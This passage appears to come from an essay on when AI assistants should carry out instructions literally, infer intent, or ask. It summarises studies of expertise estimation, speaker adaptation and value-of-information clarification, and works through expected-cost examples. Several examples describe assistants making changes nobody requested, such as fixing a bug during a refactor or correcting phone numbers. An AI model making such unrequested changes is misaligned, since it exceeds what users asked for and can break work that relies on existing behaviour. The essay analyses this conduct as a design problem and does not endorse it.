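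The best evidence is often a sentence that the sender wrote to go with the borrowed text. Researchers have begun to separate copied text from the sender's own words when they analyse prompts. In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026), a study of how students use chatbots for programming, two teaching assistants marked the passages that students had copied and pasted. An AI system could try to make the same distinction before deciding how much weight to give an exact phrase.

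Suppose the exporter's pasted specification has a ratio of 1, so the probability that she wants it followed literally stays at 20%. She also writes "it has to pass their check". If 30% of people who want literal execution would add something like that, compared with 2% of the others, the probability rises to 79%. If she writes "something along these lines" instead, and 1% of people who want literal execution would add that, compared with 20% of the others, the probability falls to about 1%. The specification is equally precise in both messages, so the difference comes entirely from a few informal words she wrote herself.

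## Deciding whether to execute, infer or ask

Besides the cues considered so far, a follower may have other evidence about a writer, such as signs of how well the writer knows the subject or a memory of what they wanted last time. The follower then has to choose whether to carry out the words literally, act on a guess about what the writer wants, or ask.

### Estimating expertise from a message

Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, tested whether a language model can tell how well someone knows a subject from one question and the way they typed it. They recruited 40 people, mainly students of chemistry, computer science or business, who used a chatbot to work on a task in each subject. For each of their 1,270 questions, the participants rated their own expertise on five levels, from novice to expert. The software recorded how long they held each key, how long they paused between keys,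 how fast they typed and how often they used backspace.

GPT-4.1 then estimated the rating for each question after seeing ten other questions from the same person with their ratings. Its estimates were wrong by an average of 0.790 levels with only the typing data, 0.488 with only the text, and 0.398 with both. Park and colleagues emphasise that the last figure is 65.7% lower than the error of the best earlier method, 1.162. But that method is a weak baseline, because just over half of the questions came from self-described novices, so answering "novice" every time would give an error of about 0.95 on the full set. The comparison with text alone is more useful, and it shows that adding the typing data reduced the error by a little under a fifth.

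Typing data helped when the wording was misleading. One self-described expert wrote "Tell me everything that you know about priority scheduling and multilevel queue scheduling". From the text alone, the model took the writer for a novice who wanted an overview. With the typing data, which showed no hesitation over the technical terms, it answered "expert". From typing data alone, the model overestimated the expertise of a chemistry beginner who typed fluently. In both cases, the explanation given with the correct answer also mentioned the person's other questions. The estimates were worse when the ten examples came from different people, so some of the accuracy comes from information about the individual.

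Park and colleagues tested how satisfied people were with explanations pitched at their estimated level of expertise. Sixteen participants came back to rate three answers to their own earlier questions. The average was 3.59 out of 5 for answers that ignored expertise, 3.98 for answers that used the model's estimate and 4.01 for answers that used the participant's own rating. People evidently like explanations at their own level, but Park and colleagues did not ask how literally participants wanted the chatbot to take their words, and nobody else seems to have tested estimated expertise as a predictor of that. The preference has little bearing on whether an expert who writes "refactor" would object to a bug fix, since even experts use the word loosely.

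Estimated expertise is probably more useful for deciding how to ask. An expert can answer a question about the word "refactor", but a newcomer may need a question about the invoices instead.

### The writer's track record

A writer's past acceptances and rejections are more direct evidence than wording. Suppose one programmer in five wants only the changes they request, and an assistant makes a small change nobody asked for. If 80% of these strict programmers and 10% of the others would object (invented figures), an objection has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises the probability that the programmer is strict from 20% to 67%. If the programmer notices the change and doesn't object, the ratio is about 0.22 and the probability falls to 5%.

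People seem to learn about each other quickly in this way. Pogue, Kurumada and Tanenhaus argue that listeners adjust how much detail they expect from each speaker. In their experiments, people who had heard a speaker use a single pair of adjectives applied what they learned to adjectives they hadn't yet heard from that speaker.

In *Listeners Adapt to Speakers' Pragmatic Competence*, Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues had 96 people play a guessing game with two partners. Participants saw three coloured shapes and a message naming a colour or a shape, and picked the object they thought their partner meant. Some messages fitted two of the objects. One of those two had no other message available, so a thoughtful partner would use the ambiguous message only for that one. This reasoning always gave the right answer with one partner, but only two times in three with the other, who chose at random among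 the true messages.

Participants mostly kept choosing the same way with both partners, but their confidence grew with the thoughtful one and fell with the random one. Sticking with their choice made sense because an inference that is right two times in three is still better than the alternative. The only way to do better was to ask, which the game didn't allow.

### Build What I Mean

In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) added questions to a similar test for AI systems, called Build What I Mean. A model places coloured blocks on a grid, following 20 instructions from one imaginary speaker and then 20 from another. Each speaker gives eight complete instructions and 12 that leave out either a colour or a number. One example asks for three blue blocks and then for "two blocks" beside them. The natural guess is that the missing colour or height matches the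 structure the model has just built.

That guess is always right for a speaker called Pragmatic Pia, but for Literal Lisa it is right on four of the 12 underspecified instructions. After each attempt, the model sees the structure the speaker meant, so it can learn which speaker's omissions it can safely fill in.

Bila and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all 2025 models with newer successors. In a preliminary experiment, the models couldn't ask questions but rated their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4. When the instructions were complete, the ratings were the same for both speakers. When something was missing, GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower for Lisa than for Pia, Gemini's 0.28 points lower and Claude's 0.1 points lower. So the ratings did reflect which speaker's incomplete instructions were the problem, to varying degrees. But Claude's average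 confidence in its guesses about Lisa was still about 3.2, which is high for guesses that follow a rule that is right one time in three.

The models also responded to this differently. Claude made the natural guess as often with Lisa as with Pia, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini began to try other colours and heights with Lisa. When Pia followed Lisa, GPT-5.1 returned to the natural guess, but Gemini never fully did. Few human participants in an earlier study with the same instructions behaved like Gemini.

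In the main experiment, the models could ask one question per instruction. A correct structure earned 10 points, an incorrect one lost 10 and asking a question lost 5. The ideal approach was to ask Lisa about anything missing and to trust Pia. The table shows the average number of questions to each speaker and the share of correct structures. Bila and colleagues don't report the points, but these can be calculated from the other figures.

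| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Points per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% | 225 |

GPT-5.1 had shown the largest drop in confidence with Lisa, but it never asked her anything. Gemini asked both speakers about almost every omission. Claude asked Lisa slightly more questions than it asked Pia. However, the three models asked only 168 questions altogether, which works out at four sessions each, so a difference of one question could easily be chance.

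A builder that made no mistakes of its own would score 240 points if it always made the natural guess, 280 if it asked about every omission, and 340 if it asked only Lisa. Gemini built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1 but lost so many points for asking questions that it finished with a lower score. It also built some structures wrongly even after getting correct answers to its questions.

When Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the speakers afterwards, every model preferred Pia's instructions. But they described Lisa as leaving out more, although both speakers left out the same amount. A model that makes this mistake might ask Lisa to write longer instructions, when the problem is that guessing doesn't work with her.

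Bila and colleagues compare the models with participants in the earlier human study, who could type questions but got no answers and lost no points for asking. Half of them never asked. The other 40 asked on 37.1% of Lisa's trials and 27.5% of Pia's, or about 7.4 and 5.5 questions respectively. Since asking did them no good, the difference between the speakers is good evidence that people were tracking whom to trust. But the contrast with the models is less clear when the half who never asked are included, because the average person then asked Lisa about one more question than Pia, the same difference as Claude's.

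Later work on the benchmark has raised accuracy without settling whether models adapt to speakers. In *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction*, Whitten, Chen and Baddam (2026) reached 94.6% on a 160-round version by adding hand-written rules to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A guess that is right with probability $p$ scores $20p-10$ points on average, and a question scores 5 if the answer is always correct, so they calculate that a builder should guess only if it is at least 75% sure. Their rules for filling in a missing number were right only about 65% of the time, so their program asks instead. Without questions, accuracy fell to 76.7%.

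Whitten and colleagues also found that asking a badly worded question can be worse than not asking. Another language model answered the program's questions, and when the program asked "How many blocks should be in the stack?", 23% of the answers were wrong because the question didn't specify which stack. At that error rate, asking is worth only 0.4 points on average, while a guess with a 65% chance of being right is worth 3. Their program therefore names the colour of the stack when it asks. However, the rules they describe don't depend on the speaker. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of Pia and Lisa using the leading models of 2026.

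### A literal speaker is not a strict one

Lisa's name is misleading here because she doesn't want strict execution, which means doing only what she said. When she writes "two blocks", she has a particular colour in mind but doesn't mention it. A builder who used any two blocks would follow her words exactly but probably still be wrong. Her record is therefore a reason to ask about missing details, which a builder working for a strict writer would have reason to leave alone.

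Suppose two managers each ask an assistant to "update the client list". The first has complained in the past that the assistant guessed wrongly which clients to add, and would welcome a question. The second has complained that the assistant also corrected phone numbers, and wants it to do only what was asked. If the assistant remembers only that both managers objected to its inferences, it will pester the second with questions about phone numbers that nobody asked it to change.

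A benchmark for the proposal would need a third speaker who gives instructions complete enough to carry out and sometimes rejects sensible additions. The models would then have to learn when not to add anything, which Build What I Mean doesn't test.

### What a mistake would cost

Suppose that an assistant has to decide whether "refactor this function" allows it to fix a bug. Let $p$ be the probability that the programmer wants the request taken literally, with no change in behaviour. If the assistant leaves the bug when the programmer wanted it fixed, the programmer has to ask again, at a cost of 2. If the assistant fixes it when the programmer wanted no change, the fix may break other code that relies on the old results, at a cost of 10. A question costs 1 for the interruption, and always gets a correct answer. These figures are invented. The expected costs are

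$$\text{execute literally: }2(1-p)\qquad\text{infer: }10p\qquad\text{ask: }1$$

The assistant starts with a probability of 0.4 that the programmer wants literal execution, perhaps because they wanted it in four of their last ten similar requests. If the wording has a likelihood ratio of 1, as pasted text may, the probability stays at 0.4. The expected loss is then 1.2 for literal execution and 4 for inference, both higher than for asking, so the assistant should ask. If the wording has a ratio of 3, the odds rise from 2:3 to 2:1, and the probability becomes 0.67. The expected loss for literal execution falls to 0.67, which is lower than for asking, so the assistant should carry out the instruction literally.

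With these losses, literal execution is best when $p$ is above 0.5, inference is best when it is below 0.1, and asking is best in between. A casual message with a ratio of 0.5 lowers the probability only to 0.25, where asking is still best. Casual wording would need a ratio below one sixth to justify inference. Exact wording needs a ratio of only 1.5 to justify literal execution, because a wrong inference is so much worse than a wrong literal execution.

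Changing the costs can make the wording irrelevant:

| Situation | Cost of wrong literal act | Cost of wrong inference | Cost of question | Best choice at 0.40 | Best choice at 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refactoring request above | 2 | 10 | 1 | Ask | Execute literally |
| Literal execution could delete the only copy of a file | 20 | 10 | 1 | Ask | Ask |
| The user can reject the extra change with one click | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Infer | Infer |
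| A question would delay the job until morning | 2 | 10 | 5 | Execute literally | Execute literally |

A cue with a ratio of 3 changes what the assistant should do only in the first situation. When a file is at stake, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 95% sure that the user meant the instruction literally, which would take a ratio of about 29. The explicit phrase "change nothing else", which was given an invented ratio of 30 in an earlier example, would barely be strong enough.

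The likelihood ratio should fit the individual writer. If a programmer phrases everything precisely, one more precise instruction gives the assistant almost no evidence of how literally it was meant, even if precise phrasing has a ratio of 3 among programmers in general. The assistant should also calculate separately for strict sense, strict scope and repair.

People weigh uncertainty and consequences in roughly this way. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) propose in *Act or Clarify?* that people ask when their best action has high expected regret, meaning how much they expect to lose by acting now instead of with full information. In the refactoring example, the expected regret is 1.2 at a probability of 0.4 and 0.67 at a probability of 0.67.

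In one experiment, 125 people imagined being a bartender or someone in a similar position and responded to a question such as "What drinks do you have?" They were most inclined to ask what the customer wanted when they had no idea and the full list was long. If the list was short, they tended to read it all out instead.

In another experiment, closer to carrying out an instruction, 118 people imagined being told to do something, such as fetch a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. They rated how likely they were to take various actions, from 0 to 100. Adding a second possible meaning raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, but adding a third made no further difference. Making a mistake more serious, for example breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer instead of opening the wrong cabinet, raised it by only about 4.5 points.

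That small effect is surprising, since the calculation above depends heavily on the consequences of each choice. But the participants were only imagining the damage. They also had no way to say they would look inside the cabinets first, so they may have preferred asking partly because it was the only careful option.

### Assistants that calculate the value of a question

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that decides for each request whether to act or ask a question first. A language model generates several possible meanings and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much better it could act after each answer. It asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for asking, is better than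 that of acting immediately.

In a household planning test, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of simulated users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44%, although it asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6% better than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as they put more effort into reasoning. The extra reasoning may have made them more confident in a guess, or better at guessing, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that these models failed to adapt to the situation.

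The researchers also tested a case that most studies of clarification leave out, where the user can correct the assistant after it acts. REVOIR often found that asking had no advantage in this case. If someone asks for a chart and the assistant picks the wrong colour, saying "make it blue" takes no longer than answering a question about colour. But correcting an email after the assistant has sent it takes longer than answering a question beforehand.

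All of this depends on reasonable estimates of how bad a mistake or an interruption would be. REVOIR lets the user set the penalty for asking a question, but few people could say how many interruptions would be as bad as one broken spreadsheet. An assistant can still use rough distinctions, such as whether an action is easy to undo and whether anyone is available to answer.

### Questions are costly too

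People delegate a task so they can stop thinking about it, and an assistant that keeps asking questions defeats that purpose. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that a question takes time, delays the work and may make an employee look incompetent to a superior, though they didn't test these effects. Career concerns don't apply to an AI system, but a user who tires of its questions may stop reading them or switch to a setting that lets it act without asking.

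The number of questions isn't a good measure of the burden, however. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to train a small language model to ask about details missing from image requests. They then tested it on 76 people over 456 rounds. In each round, a participant described a photograph they were shown and answered up to 15 questions from the assistant, stopping whenever they liked. The assistant then wrote a final description, which an image generator turned into a picture.

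Participants answered an average of 2.81 questions per round from the trained assistant and 4.90 from the same model without the training. With the trained assistant, the final pictures were still slightly but reliably closer to the photographs, and the average round took 440 seconds instead of 534. But each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer, so people read and wrote more in total.

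Good questions can therefore save time, but M R and colleagues didn't measure whether people found them less annoying. The participants were also paid to reproduce a photograph that stayed in front of them. But someone who asks for "a nice picture for the newsletter" may have no answer to a question about the colour of the tablecloth, and may be happy to let the assistant choose.

The assistant also had an easier job than a real assistant would, because it asked a question at every turn until the participant stopped. The trained models had learned what to ask, but in simulations where they had to decide for themselves when to stop, they stopped too early and recovered fewer of the missing details.

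### Stating a reading before acting

An assistant can avoid some questions by saying how it understands the instruction and then going ahead, as OpenAI's guidance on missing details suggests. In the refactoring example, it could write, "I'll restructure the function but leave the totals as they are, including cancelled invoices." The programmer needs to reply only if that interpretation is wrong.

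Suppose that reading the statement costs the programmer 0.2, that they notice a mistaken reading in time 80% of the time, and that correcting it costs 1, the same as answering a question. With the original costs and a probability of 0.4, a literal reading is wrong 60% of the time. The expected cost of stating it and going ahead is

$$0.2+0.6\times(0.8\times 1+0.2\times 2)=0.92$$

That is slightly better than asking, which has a loss of 1. If the programmer notices only half of the mistakes, the loss rises to 1.1 and asking is better. Announcing an inference is worse than asking even if the programmer notices 80% of mistakes. The loss is then 1.32, because a missed mistake has a loss of 10.

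Announcing an action works best when it is the more cautious option and the user is likely to read the announcement in time to object. If the announcement comes near the end of a long progress report, after the assistant has changed the code, the user learns of the choice too late to prevent the change. As with questions, a newcomer is more likely to spot a mistake if the announcement describes the result.

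### The same wish in different words

Suppose two users both want only what they asked for, but one writes formally and the other casually. The assistant gives formal style a likelihood ratio of 3 for a literal wish and casual style a ratio of 0.5. Starting from 0.4, it puts the probability of a literal wish at 0.67 for the formal writer and 0.25 for the casual one. With the original losses, the casual writer only has to answer an extra question. But if the loss from a wrong inference is 3 instead of 10, inferring becomes the best choice at 0.25, and the casual writer gets changes they didn't want.

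One objection is that this is unfair. The two users have the same wish, and the casual one may be typing on a phone, have little formal education or, like the second-language writers discussed earlier, have less control over style in English. People also treat each other this way. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025), in *Beliefs About the Speaker’s Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, note that interpretations of the same words can change with the speaker's identity, as in the experiments with nerdy and laid-back characters. But a person who misjudges colleagues does limited damage, while an AI system would repeat the same mistake with millions of users.

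Typing data makes the problem worse. Park and colleagues warn that it may reflect fatigue, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment instead of expertise. A user with a tremor who pauses over technical terms can't correct a misreading of those pauses by choosing better words. Language models can also introduce unintended bias. REVOIR avoids using a model's own probabilities to judge how well a message fits an intention, because they often change with typos and text length. An assistant that took its likelihood ratios directly from such probabilities could treat people who make spelling mistakes as if they wanted something different.

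Defenders of the proposal can reply that every inference from evidence treats some people differently from others who want the same thing. If the assistant ignored wording, it would treat users with different wishes alike, and those who had carefully written "only" would have good reason to complain. That reply works for explicit restrictions, which almost anyone can add once they know that the assistant will respect them. It is much weaker for style, because telling people to write more formally if they want the assistant to obey them puts the burden on those who find formal writing hardest.

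As a compromise, the assistant could treat style as a reason for more caution but never as permission to do more. In the example where a wrong inference has a penalty of 3, it would leave the probability that the casual writer meant the instruction literally at 0.4 instead of lowering it to 0.25. Asking is then the best choice, so the casual writer gets a question instead of unwanted changes. If the ratio of 0.5 is correct, most casual writers would have been happy with the inference. Asking them has a penalty of 1, whereas acting on the inference would have had an average penalty of 0.75. The extra 0.25 per request seems acceptable in return for protecting the people the assistant would otherwise misread.

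The rule leaves some inequality, because casual writers still have to answer a question that formal writers never see. An assistant that remembers the answer can avoid asking again, and over time it can rely less on guesses about casual writers and more on what it knows about this user. Developers could also test for unequal treatment directly by giving an assistant pairs of requests that differ only in style and counting how often it oversteps. Unlike the experiments on email assistants, this test would need tasks in which the assistant is likely to do too much.
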